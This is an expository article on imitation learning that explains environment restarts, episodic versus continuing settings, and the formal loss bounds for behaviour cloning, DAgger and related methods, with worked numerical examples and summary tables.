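# Imitation learning with and without environment restarts, and the limits of its formal guarantees

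## What it means for an environment to restart

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the imitator, learns to act by copying the actions of a demonstrator. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert" or "mentor", though the theory does not require it to be good at the task. The demonstrator may be a person, a rule of thumb or, as in some of the work that *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) reviews, an exact optimisation algorithm that takes a lot of computation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists applications in robotics, self-driving cars, helicopter flight, games and text generation. It also gives the usual reason for using imitation learning, which is that it is often simple to show a robot how to grasp something but hard to write down a numerical reward that would lead it to do so.

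Almost all proofs about when an imitator will do about as well as its demonstrator assume that the environment restarts, meaning that the imitator gets a fresh copy after each attempt, whatever it did to the previous copy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, found this assumption in all the formal work before their own. It is still standard, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) includes it in the definition of the problem.

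### Why imitation is not ordinary prediction

At each step, an imitator takes an action and receives an observation. The history is the full record of actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each history. The environment is everything that responds to the actions, such as the road and the other drivers, or the other person in an email exchange. Formally, it is a probability distribution over the next observation, given the history and the latest action.

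Histories get long, so most theory replaces them with states. A state is a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to the future. In chess, the position on the board, together with a few details such as castling rights, is nearly a state, because how the pieces got there barely affects what can happen next. An environment whose next state depends only on the current state and action is called a Markov decision process, or MDP, and a policy for it can choose actions from the state alone.

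Imitation learning resembles a prediction problem in which a program predicts the demonstrator's next action, but the program's actions affect the inputs it receives later. Standard statistical learning assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."), meaning that each is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. A program that sorts photographs fits this assumption well enough, because a wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next. But if a program that steers a car turns the wheel slightly too far, the next camera image shows the car nearer the verge, and a careful demonstrator may never have recorded an image like that. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes the result as a compounding of errors, in which one wrong action leads to unfamiliar observations,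 and those lead to more wrong actions. If every run lasted a single step, imitation would be ordinary prediction.

### Episodes and restarts

An episode is one run of the environment, lasting at most T steps, where T is the horizon. In the definition that Viano and colleagues use, an episodic MDP includes a starting distribution $\nu_0$, from which the first state of each episode is drawn, $s_1 \sim \nu_0$. At each step, the policy picks an action and the transition rule gives the next state, until the episode ends.

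An environment restarts between episodes if the first state of every episode is a new draw from the same $\nu_0$, independent of everything that happened in earlier episodes, and the transition rule stays the same. Many authors call this a "reset." In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) state the central condition as the new start's independence from the state in which the previous episode ended.

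With restarts, once the imitator has fixed a policy $\pi$ for an episode, the distribution of that episode depends on nothing in the past except $\pi$. If the demonstrator runs the same policy n times, the n recordings are i.i.d., even though the steps within each recording are not. If an imitator revises its policy between episodes, their distributions can differ, but only because the policy changed, not because an earlier episode damaged the environment.

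How often restarts happen is a matter of degree. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, model it with one number ε, the chance at each step that the next state comes from the starting distribution instead of from the ordinary dynamics:

$$\tilde p(\cdot \mid s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p(\cdot \mid s,a) + \varepsilon\,\rho(\cdot)$$

Here p is the ordinary transition rule and ρ is their symbol for the starting distribution. A restart comes every 1/ε steps on average. Sharma and colleagues estimate that typical benchmarks restart every 100 to 1,000 steps, which for a robot means every few seconds or minutes. If a person intervened only every few hours or days to restart the environment, restarts would come every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. When ε = 0, the starting distribution supplies only the first state.

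Restarting a simulator takes no effort, but with a real robot somebody has to put the objects back or write a script that does. *Leave no Trace* (2017) proposes that the robot learn to do this itself. Its exact test of success is that the distribution over the states in which the tidying ends matches the original starting distribution, whatever state the tidying began from. This makes each episode's start independent of how the previous one ended, so a robot that tidied well after a good episode and badly after a poor one would fail the test.

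### One unbroken history

Cohen and colleagues drop restarts altogether, for training as well as for use. They write $a_t$ for the action at step t and $o_t$ for the observation. Their imitator can also hand a step to the demonstrator, a request known as a query, so they add a marker $q_t$, equal to 1 if the demonstrator chose the action and 0 if the imitator did. The triple $h_t = (q_t, a_t, o_t)$ is one entry in the record, and

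$$h_{<t} = (h_0, h_1, \ldots, h_{t-1})$$

is the history before step t. A policy π gives the probabilities of $q_t$ and $a_t$ given $h_{<t}$. The environment, μ, gives the probability of $o_t$ given $h_{<t}$, $q_t$ and $a_t$. Together they determine a probability distribution $P^\pi_\mu$ over infinite histories, and the imitator lives through a single draw from it.

Cohen and colleagues explain, for readers used to MDPs, that the state in their setting is the whole history. The MDP condition then holds trivially, because the history contains everything the future could depend on. But the history grows by one entry at every step, so no state ever occurs twice, and a learner can apply what it learned at one moment to another only by making some further assumption about the demonstrator.

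A restarting environment is a special case of this setting, in which μ depends only on the part of $h_{<t}$ since the latest restart. In a non-restarting environment, μ can depend on all of $h_{<t}$, so an action at step 3 can still influence the observation at step three million, though it need not. A robot that works without restarts can still undo some of its actions. An arm that practises closing a door can open it again, as Sharma and colleagues point out, but if it pushes an object out of its own reach, it cannot repair the mistake.

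### What a restart supplies

A restart gives the learner three different things at one stroke.

For a statistician, the most important benefit of restarts is that they supply independent samples. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, assumes n i.i.d. demonstrator runs, which justifies using the average over a sample to estimate the average over the whole distribution. A million steps from one unbroken history may hold far less information than a million steps from separate episodes, because one early event may affect every later step.

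Restarts also limit the cost of a mistake. Ross and colleagues assume that each step costs between 0 and 1, so an episode of T steps can cost at most T, and an error at step t can add at most T − t + 1 before the restart clears its effects. Without a restart, the same error might cost 1 at every later step forever, and the total would have no limit. The limit with restarts exists partly because the model caps the cost of each step and assigns no cost to anything after the episode ends.

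Finally, the learner faces the same situations again. If it makes a mistake at a junction, it will return to that junction, perhaps many times, and can get the demonstrator's advice or try something else.

Three versions of a card game show that independent samples, repeated attempts at the same situation, and a limit on losses can each occur without the other two. In the first, the dealer shuffles a full pack before each round and lays it out face up, and the player bets on credit with no limit on the stakes. The layouts are independent, but one bad bet can lose any amount, and a pack has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, so no layout will realistically come up twice. In the second, the dealer never shuffles, each layout extends the previous one in a way that depends on all the player's earlier moves, and the player puts down one coin at the outset and can never lose more than that. Losses are limited,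 but the layouts depend on one another and none recurs. In the third, the dealer picks one of seven layouts at random to begin with and then goes through all seven in a fixed order, and the player again has unlimited credit. The player gets another try at each layout every seven rounds, but each layout determines the next, and a single bet can still be ruinous.

Some experiments have measured what learners lose when restarts become rare, but they used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, rather than imitation learning. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) took two robot-control models that had already learned from demonstrations and trained them further on simulated pick-and-place tasks of 80 steps each. When the experimenters reset the scene before every task, OpenVLA reached a success rate of 65%. With a reset every four tasks it reached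 37%, and with a reset every 32 tasks, 0%. SpatialVLA fell from 65% to 25% and then 2%. In the long stretches between resets, the robot scattered the objects beyond its reach, after which no attempt could succeed and the model had nothing to learn from.

The experiment removes independence and repeated chances together, so their separate contributions cannot be measured exactly. One variation suggests that repeated chances matter. Wu and colleagues added a rule that reset the scene whenever an object had fallen off the table or left the robot's reach, which let the robot practise again when it otherwise could not. SpatialVLA's success under the schedule with the rarest resets rose from 14% (a figure that already includes some help, described below) to 64%.

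### Things that resemble a restart

Restarting an agent does not restart its environment, though the two are easy to confuse. In an engineering article on long coding jobs, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes "context resets", in which the developer clears the model's working memory and starts a fresh agent with a written handoff from the old one. The new agent remembers nothing of the old agent's steps beyond that handoff, but it inherits the old agent's files. In the notation above, the policy has lost access to most of $h_{<t}$, while μ still depends on all of it. This is nearly the opposite of an environment restart, because past actions keep their effects while the agent loses most of its record of them.

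With robots, a restart can also be partial. Wu and colleagues returned only the arm to its usual pose between tasks, which needs no human help, and left every object where it lay. This raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points when the scene was reset every four tasks and by 10 points when it was reset every 32. The 14% above already includes this help. Farrahi and Mahmood likewise reset a simulated arm every 50 steps but left its target in place. Without those resets, learning failed or became much slower in most of their ten runs, and the arm often sat still or jammed against the limit of its joint. Resetting the body can therefore help considerably, but it does not undo changes the body has made to its surroundings.

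A simulator can offer more than a restart. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of access. With ordinary episodic access, each run begins from the starting distribution. A "local simulator" lets the learner return to any state it has already seen, and a "generative model" lets it try any action in any state. If a situation arises in one episode out of a thousand, a learner with ordinary restarts needs a thousand episodes on average to see it again, while a learner with a local simulator can return to it directly after the first encounter.

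Developers of software agents now build this kind of return into training. *CoMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restores a text environment to an earlier state and runs two branches from it, one starting with the demonstrator's action and the other with the agent's proposed action, to see which ends better. It does this only in the early phase of training, and says the procedure would not carry over to live websites with irreversible side effects. A restart can restore only what is on the program's own machine, so it cannot undo a sent email. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes during training, divides an agent's environment into files, running processes and external systems, and can restore the first two only because a sandbox prevents the agent from touching the third. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes saved copies that include a browser's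 memory and can start several branches from the same moment, but warns that the branches may unfold differently once they involve outside services.

A task can have a finite horizon without restarts. *You Only Live Once* (2022) studies single-life reinforcement learning, in which an agent has one long trial, without human help, that ends when it completes the task. If the trial has a fixed maximum length and each step has a bounded cost, the total cost is bounded, but the agent has no second trial to learn from. Dividing a run into episodes does not restart the environment either. If an experimenter logs "end of episode" every 80 steps without resetting anything, each new episode starts where the last one ended.

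It also matters when the restarts occur. Training and use are separate questions, and all four combinations appear in the literature.

| | Each use begins from a fresh start | Use is one unbroken history |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent restarts in training | Most imitation theory, including Viano and colleagues | Practice in a simulator, followed by work in the live environment |
| Few or no restarts in training | Wu and colleagues; the "deployment setting" of Sharma and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues; the "continuing setting" of Sharma and colleagues |

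Work in the lower left corner is often called "reset-free", which can mislead because testing still involves resets. A cleaning robot of this kind learns without anyone tidying up after it, but researchers then test it on one messy house at a time, each from a fresh start. In the continuing setting, they would measure how clean the robot kept a single house over its lifetime. The top right corner is only as safe as its simulator is accurate, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that any simulation could anticipate, for instance, the needs of real clients who correspond with a sales agent.

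### The shared aim

With or without restarts, an imitator copies the demonstrator's actions so that events unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting. In the notation of Cohen and colleagues, the distribution $P^{\pi^i}_\mu$ should be close to $P^{\pi^d}_\mu$, where $\pi^i$ is the imitator's policy and $\pi^d$ is the demonstrator's.

In the episodic setting, matching the demonstrator's distribution over whole episodes is nearly the same as earning as much reward. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) cites a result of Foster and colleagues that if the two distributions are close, the imitator's reward cannot fall far short of the demonstrator's. Conversely, if the imitator's reward is close under every possible reward function, the distributions must be close too. When the reward is unknown, the imitator therefore has to match the distribution. Viano and colleagues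 instead study imitators that match the demonstrator's total reward while visiting quite different states. This is easier for a small model to learn but leaves open what else may happen during an episode.

Without restarts, the same aim is harder to check. Only one history takes place, so nobody can run the demonstrator and the imitator a thousand times each and compare the results. The comparison has to be with events that did not happen, and it requires a condition that Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. If clients answered a message differently on learning that a program wrote it, an imitator that copied the demonstrator's messages perfectly would still not produce the demonstrator's results.

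The timing of errors also matters more when the environment never restarts. An imitator that eventually becomes accurate may still have made early errors that continue to affect the state. Suppose it does something irreversible at step 3 and matches its demonstrator exactly from step 1,000 onwards. It is then acting as the demonstrator would, but in a situation the demonstrator might never have reached.

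## What has been proved for environments that restart

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. A demonstrator performs the task n times, with the environment restarting before each attempt, and a learner fits a policy that predicts the recorded actions. The learner does not act during training, so every training example comes from a state that the demonstrator reached. Much of the theory since 2010 concerns how badly such a learner can perform, and how much it gains if it can also act in the environment or ask the demonstrator questions.

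### The basic bound for behaviour cloning

Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. In the states the demonstrator visits, the imitator chooses a different action with probability ε at each step. As before, each step has a cost between 0 and 1.

Until its first mistake, the imitator has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still among the demonstrator's states and its error rate is still ε. After that, its errors can compound until the next restart. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add up the loss over the possible times of the first mistake. That mistake comes at step t with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs at most T − t + 1. If J(π) is the expected total cost of an episode under policy π, then

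$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^d)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the imitator's policy and $\pi^d$ the demonstrator's. The loss is of order T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the imitator makes a mistake in just under 10% of episodes, and the sum is 4.9. If each mistake lost one step and the imitator then continued as if it had not made one, the expected loss would be only Tε = 0.1. Doubling the episode to 200 steps raises the sum to 18.8, nearly four times as much.

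The usual statement of the theorem has T²ε on the right-hand side, which is 10 in this example, or about twice the sum. It is larger because the theorem defines ε as an average over the steps, and the mistakes may all come early. If the imitator errs with probability 0.1 at step 1 and never errs on the demonstrator's states after that, its average error rate is still 0.001, but its expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Ross and colleagues cite examples in which the loss grows as T²ε, so nobody can improve the bound using the error rate alone. Since the loss in an episode can't exceed T, the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 1/T, which is an error rate of 1% over 100 steps.

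### The founding results

Two groups published general analyses in 2010. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, assumed m independent episodes by the demonstrator, all from the same starting distribution, with labels on the demonstrator's states only. For each step of the episode, a standard classification algorithm learns to predict the action from the state. They assumed very little about the environment, which could have infinitely many states, and they allowed the demonstrator to choose its actions partly at random. If the imitator is deterministic and disagrees with the demonstrator with probability at most ε at every step, they proved that its total reward falls short by at most

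$$2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,T^2R_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward a single state can give.

The bound contains √ε because the demonstrator may act randomly. The proof picks a threshold ε₁ and separates the states in which the demonstrator takes the imitator's action with probability at least 1 − ε₁ from the rest. Disagreements in these states reduce the total reward over an episode by at most ε₁T² (taking $R_{\max}$ = 1). The remaining states make up at most a fraction ε/ε₁ of the demonstrator's states and reduce the total reward by at most (ε/ε₁)T². The sum of the two terms is smallest when ε₁ = √ε, which gives a bound of 2√ε T². For T = 100, this is below the trivial limit of 100 only if the classifiers err less than once in 40,000 steps.

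Syed and Schapire also proved a bound that is tighter when the demonstrator is close to optimal. If the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy by some amount, the imitator loses at most that amount plus $4\varepsilon T^3R_{\max}$. At an error rate of one in a million, this is 4 plus the demonstrator's shortfall, whereas the general bound gives 20. Intuitively, if an optimal demonstrator goes left half the time and right half the time in the same situation, both choices must be equally good. A deterministic imitator will mispredict half of those choices but lose no reward.

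Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the T²ε bound and changed the training to improve on it. In their "forward training" method, the learner trains a separate policy for each step, in order. For step t, it starts new episodes, runs the policies for steps 1 to t − 1, and gets the demonstrator's action for the state it has reached. Each policy is therefore trained on the states it will encounter in use, including those that result from earlier mistakes. The method needs new episodes from the starting distribution in each of T rounds, and a demonstrator who can label the states the imitator reaches.

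How much this helps depends on how cheaply the demonstrator could recover from the imitator's mistakes. Let $Q_k(s,a)$ be the expected cost of the next k steps if somebody takes action a in state s and the demonstrator does everything afterwards. The condition, often called recoverability, is that

$$Q_{T-t+1}(s,a)-Q_{T-t+1}(s,\pi^d)\le u$$

for every action a, every step t and every state s that the imitator can reach. In words, one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost, provided the demonstrator takes over straight away. If the imitator has error rate ε on its own states, then

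$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^d)+uT\varepsilon.$$

To prove this, Ross and colleagues consider a series of runs in which the imitator acts for the first t steps and the demonstrator for the rest. Consecutive runs differ only in who acts at one step. The imitator and demonstrator disagree at that step with some probability, and a disagreement adds at most u to the loss, so adding up all T changes gives a bound of uTε. Suppose a driver can always bring a drifting car back to its lane with a total loss of 5, so that u = 5. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.5. If one wrong turn of the wheel can ruin the whole episode, u is 100 and the bound is back to 10.

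Forward training is impractical for long tasks because it needs a separate policy for each of the T steps and produces nothing usable until it has trained them all. Ross and Bagnell's alternative, SMILe, uses the same policy at every step. The demonstrator chooses every action at first, and learned policies choose a slightly larger share in each round. The result is a random mixture of all the policies trained, some worse than others, and the guarantee requires about T² log T rounds.

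Ross and colleagues (the same two authors with Gordon) introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to get a single deterministic policy with a similar guarantee. It works as follows:

1. The demonstrator performs some episodes, and the learner trains a policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The imitator runs its current policy in new episodes. Optionally, the demonstrator chooses the action at a random fraction of the steps, and this fraction shrinks from round to round.
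3. The demonstrator labels every state in those episodes with the action it would have taken there.
4. The learner adds these labels to all its earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the learner keeps whichever policy does best on a validation test.

The proof treats each round as one move in a game of online prediction. In round i, the learner chooses a policy and is then scored by that policy's average error on the states it has just produced. If the error measure is bounded and strongly convex, training on all the data so far is a "no-regret" strategy, meaning that, averaged over many rounds, the learner does almost as well as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Since the average error is low, at least one of the policies must have a low error on the states it produces itself, as the recoverability bound requires.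 The loss is then at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the average error of the best candidate policy over all the rounds.

The demonstrator's true policy need not be among the candidates, though if no candidate resembles it, ε will be large and the guarantee weak. The method also uses a great many restarts. Ross and colleagues prove the result for about u²T² log(1/δ) rounds with a fixed number of episodes per round, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For T = 100, u = 5 and δ = 0.05, that is roughly 750,000 rounds, ignoring a constant factor. They note that a finer analysis might show that far fewer rounds are enough.

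DAgger also asks the demonstrator for a label at every step, which is tedious for a person. Judah, Fern and Dietterich tried to reduce the number of labels in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (journal version: Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014, *Active Imitation Learning*). They used active learning, in which a program chooses which examples are labelled. Suppose a driver brakes whenever the car ahead is closer than some fixed distance. A learner that is given random examples needs about 1/ε of them to find that distance to within an error rate of ε. A learner that chooses its questions can halve the range of possible distances each time, so it needs only about log(1/ε).

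Such a learner needs a stock of unlabelled states to choose from, and these must be states where the demonstrator's answers would be useful. For example, asking what to do when a bicycle is already certain to fall over wastes the demonstrator's time. The demonstrator's own states would be suitable, but the learner can reach step t of a demonstrator's episode only by having the demonstrator act t times, and each of those actions counts as a label. Judah and colleagues therefore take the states from the imitator's episodes in a simulator. Their algorithm, RAIL, trains one policy in T rounds, and in each round it selects its questions from the states that the previous round's policy visits.

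According to the summary in Cohen and colleagues, a learner that only watches the demonstrator needs on the order of T³/Δ labels to keep its total loss below Δ, while one that can ask the demonstrator for labels needs on the order of T log(T³/Δ). For T = 100 and Δ = 1, that is a million labels against about 1,400, ignoring constants. The result assumes that the demonstrator is deterministic, that the class of candidate policies has limited flexibility, and that this class contains the demonstrator's true policy (realizability). The saving applies only to labels. The learner can run the simulator far more often than it asks for a label, and every run begins from the same starting distribution.

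### What no method can beat

The guarantees described so far are upper bounds on the loss of particular methods. Rajaraman and colleagues asked how well any method could do in an MDP with S states, given N episodes. They compared three learners. The first only receives N recordings. The second runs N episodes itself and can query the demonstrator at each state. The third has N recordings and also knows exactly how the environment responds to every action.

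When the learner has only recordings, behaviour cloning of a deterministic demonstrator loses at most about ST²/N. The imitator can make mistakes only in states that no recording contains. If the demonstrator visits a state with probability p at a given step, all N recordings miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that the recordings miss this state and a future episode visits it is therefore p(1 − p)^N, which is at most 1/(eN), where e ≈ 2.72. Summing over S states gives an error rate of at most S/(eN), and multiplying by T² gives the bound.

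They then proved that no method can improve on ST²/N by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it can query the demonstrator throughout its own N episodes. In a state that it never visited during training, the learner knows neither what the demonstrator would do nor where any action would lead. The proof constructs an environment in which a learner that guesses wrong in such a state loses all reward for the rest of the episode. DAgger therefore cannot beat plain cloning in general. This is consistent with the uTε bound, because recovery is impossible in such an environment, so u is close to T.

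This lower bound is stronger than the earlier evidence that T²ε is tight. Ross and Bagnell's example contains a policy with error rate ε that loses about T²ε, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would not learn that policy. In that example, it copies the demonstrator perfectly after a single recording.

Knowing how the environment responds does help. The algorithm Mimic-MD copies the demonstrator in states that appear in the recordings. In all other states, it uses its model of the environment to choose actions that bring the distribution of states close to the demonstrator's. Its loss is of order ST^{3/2}/N for a deterministic demonstrator. With 50 states, 100 steps and 10,000 recordings, the bound falls from 50 to 5, ignoring constants. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) shows that T^{3/2} is the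 best possible dependence on the horizon in this setting when there are at least three states. However, an exact model is a demanding assumption, since it amounts to a perfect simulator.

### Cloning without a penalty for long episodes

By 2020 it was natural to conclude that recordings alone lead to a loss that grows with the square of the horizon. Foster and colleagues showed that this depends on how one counts the errors and on what kind of policies the learner considers. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which picks the policy that minimises

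$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)},$$

where i numbers the recordings. This is the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, and it is also how developers usually train language models to predict text. If there are M candidate policies, the demonstrator is deterministic and the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator loses at most

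$$\frac{8R\log(2M/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon does not appear in the formula. With a million candidates, 1,000 recordings, δ = 0.05 and a task that scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, the bound is 0.14 whether an episode lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

A simplified argument, for deterministic candidates only, shows why the bound does not depend explicitly on the horizon. Suppose a candidate departs from the demonstrator at some point in a fraction p of episodes. The chance that it agrees with all n recordings is (1 − p)^n, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. With M candidates, it is therefore unlikely that any candidate that agrees with all the recordings has p much larger than (log M)/n. The imitator loses at most R in each episode where it departs from the demonstrator and nothing in the others, so its loss is at most about R(log M)/n.

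The older analysis took (log M)/n as the error rate per step, multiplied it by T to get the chance of any mistake in an episode, and multiplied by up to T again to get the reward lost. Foster and colleagues bound the chance of a mistake per episode directly. The demonstrator's and imitator's episodes are identical up to the first disagreement, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting. The full proof uses a measure of distance between probability distributions over whole episodes, which also covers candidates that act at random.

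The result requires the true policy to be among the candidates and the n recordings to be independent episodes from the same start. If the loss at each step can be as large as 1, then R = T, and the total loss grows in proportion to the horizon; in the example above, with T = 100, it would be 14. The number of candidates, M, must also not grow too quickly with T, which is a reasonable condition for a neural network that uses the same parameters at every step. If the learner instead chooses a separate policy for each step from a million options, M is a million to the power T, so log M grows in proportion to T. The loss can then grow as T² again, in agreement with Rajaraman and colleagues.

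A random demonstrator is also harder to copy, because the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. When each step can add 1 to the loss, a useful guarantee may require on the order of $T^2$ recordings. Foster and colleagues prove that this requirement is unavoidable in the worst case, though it drops to order $T$ if no single action changes the expected total by much.

In experiments, they trained imitators for a simulated walking robot over 50 to 500 steps and for an Atari game over 50 to 300 steps. With the total reward on a fixed scale, the longer tasks needed no more recordings than the shorter ones.

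Querying the demonstrator does not improve this bound in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method loses at least a constant times T/n. This holds even if the method can query the demonstrator, knows how the environment works, and can recover from any mistake with a loss of 1.

### Continuous actions

These arguments all depend on the imitator usually choosing exactly the same action as the demonstrator. That is reasonable for words or chess moves, but a steering angle is a real number. A learned policy will almost never reproduce it exactly, so it makes small errors at almost every step instead of occasional large ones.

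Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that compounding error can be much worse than T². If an uncorrected deviation grows by 10% at each step, an error of one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps. Unstable systems, such as a pole balanced on a fingertip, can amplify errors this way, but the paper proves that exponential growth in error is also possible in exponentially stable systems, where the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast both when the system is left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. The learner gets n independent recordings from a common starting distribution, does not know the dynamics, and cannot act or ask questions during training. If its policy is smooth and deterministic, its error in use can exceed its error on the demonstrator's states by a factor that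 grows exponentially with T. Adding random noise to its actions does not help if the noise is the same size in every state.

The proof uses two systems, each with a demonstrator that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The recordings do not contain enough information for the learner to tell which system it is in. Applying no control would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the demonstrator. Any smooth policy that copies the recordings well makes one of the two systems unstable, and small errors then compound. In a simulation of such a system, a policy that applied no control had larger errors at first, but they did not build up, and it eventually did better than every learned policy.

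Some techniques that roboticists already use can avoid this result. One is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at a time before observing the state again. Another is diffusion models, which generate actions by a random process that can vary greatly between states. In the simulation, diffusion did better than ordinary cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions helped further. Simple cloning is also enough if the demonstrator keeps the system stable and the recordings are spread widely enough around its usual path, since they then show how to correct small deviations. But if the system may be unstable and nothing guarantees such a spread, no method that learns only from recordings can prevent exponential growth in the worst case.

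### When it helps to ask the demonstrator

Interactive methods often beat cloning in practice, which is puzzling if Foster and colleagues are right that querying the expert has no general advantage. Several recent papers explain the difference by relaxing one of the assumptions behind that result.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, measure labelling effort by the number of states labelled. Foster and colleagues count whole episodes, so labelling one state counts as much as labelling all T. Li and Zhang's algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy from a fresh start, picks one random state from the episode, asks the demonstrator for the action there, and immediately updates the policy. For a deterministic demonstrator whose policy is among the M candidates, the loss after N labels is of order uT(log M)/N.

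With T = R = 100, u = 2, a million candidates and 10,000 labels, STAGGER's bound is about 0.3, leaving out constants and the allowance for failure. The same number of labels makes only 100 full demonstrations, for which the cloning bound is about 14. Labeling isolated states probably takes a person more effort per action than doing the task, but in this example STAGGER would still have the lower bound for the same effort unless each label took about 50 times as much (in general, R/u times). However, STAGGER uses one restart per label, so it would need 10,000 restarts here, compared with 100 for cloning. On four simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps, STAGGER often matched cloning with half as many labels.

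A demonstrator may also make random slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* models a demonstrator who follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise takes an action drawn from a noise distribution. The learner has to match the good policy without the slips. With η = 0.1, only about one in 38,000 recordings of 100 steps is free of slips. The others may leave the good policy's path early, so they show little of what it would do later. The paper proves that once η is larger than about 1/T, where T is the horizon, the number of recordings a learner needs can grow exponentially with T, even if the learner knows the size and form of the noise.

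Queries along the imitator's own path avoid the problem, because a slip in the answer produces one bad label but doesn't send the episode off course. The number of rounds then grows no faster than T² when the learner knows the noise. If the good policy is deterministic, the learner doesn't need to know the noise, and the number doesn't have to depend on T, provided slips are not too frequent. The researchers tested this by having a small language model learn to solve school mathematics problems from a larger one. When they made the larger model's answers more random, training on the small model's own attempts worked much better than training on recorded answers.

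Realizability often fails too. A human driver can read a traffic officer's hand signals, which a car's sensors may miss, and a robot arm wears out until it no longer moves like the one in the recordings. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot copy the demonstrator everywhere and so have to find out which mistakes matter most. The learner acts in the environment but does not query the demonstrator. It has a stronger kind of restart that lets it begin an episode from any state in the demonstrator's recordings, so it does not have to search for useful states. If the true policy is among the candidates, these restarts can exponentially reduce the interaction needed.

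When the demonstrator's policy is not among the learner's candidates, practising from the demonstrator's states can be misguided. A humanoid robot might learn to land a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that it helps to start some episodes from states that a good policy within the robot's abilities would visit. These states may come from clumsier demonstrations or from recordings of a robot playing with objects. They also give a condition under which starting from the demonstrator's states still avoids a loss of order T². Roughly, small improvements at those states must be able to bring the learner close to the best achievable result, whatever the reward is.

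Queries can also make up for a learner that is too simple to represent the demonstrator's policy. Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, only has to represent the demonstrator's value function, which gives the expected future reward of each action in each state if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. Like forward training, OVI works through the episode one step at a time, asking for the demonstrator's actions in states that the imitator reaches. Viano and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, learning from recordings alone requires a number of recordings that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the demonstrator's policy.

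OVI is guaranteed to need at most on the order of T⁵/Δ⁴ queries when the total reward is at most 1, where Δ is the acceptable loss. For T = 100 and Δ = 0.1 that is 10¹⁴, so the theorem is useful mainly for showing which assumptions are enough. In the experiments, OVI did better than both cloning and DAgger with ten rounds of queries, especially when the imitator's neural network was much smaller than the demonstrator's.

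### The number of restarts

Inverting these guarantees gives the number of episodes, and therefore restarts, needed to keep the loss below Δ. The table omits constants and all logarithms except log M. Every episode in the table begins from the ordinary starting distribution.

| Setting | Source | Who acts | Which states carry labels | Order of episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S states, deterministic demonstrator | Rajaraman and colleagues | Demonstrator | All of the demonstrator's | ST²/Δ |
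| The same, with an exact model of the environment | Rajaraman and colleagues | Demonstrator | All of the demonstrator's | ST^{3/2}/Δ |
| M candidates, deterministic demonstrator | Foster and colleagues | Demonstrator | All of the demonstrator's | R log M/Δ |
| M candidates, random demonstrator | Foster and colleagues | Demonstrator | All of the demonstrator's | At most R² log M/Δ² |
| M candidates, cheap recovery | Li and Zhang | Imitator | One per episode | uT log M/Δ |
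| M candidates, known noise, R fixed | *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* | Imitator | All of the imitator's | T² log M/(Δ²(1 − η)²) |

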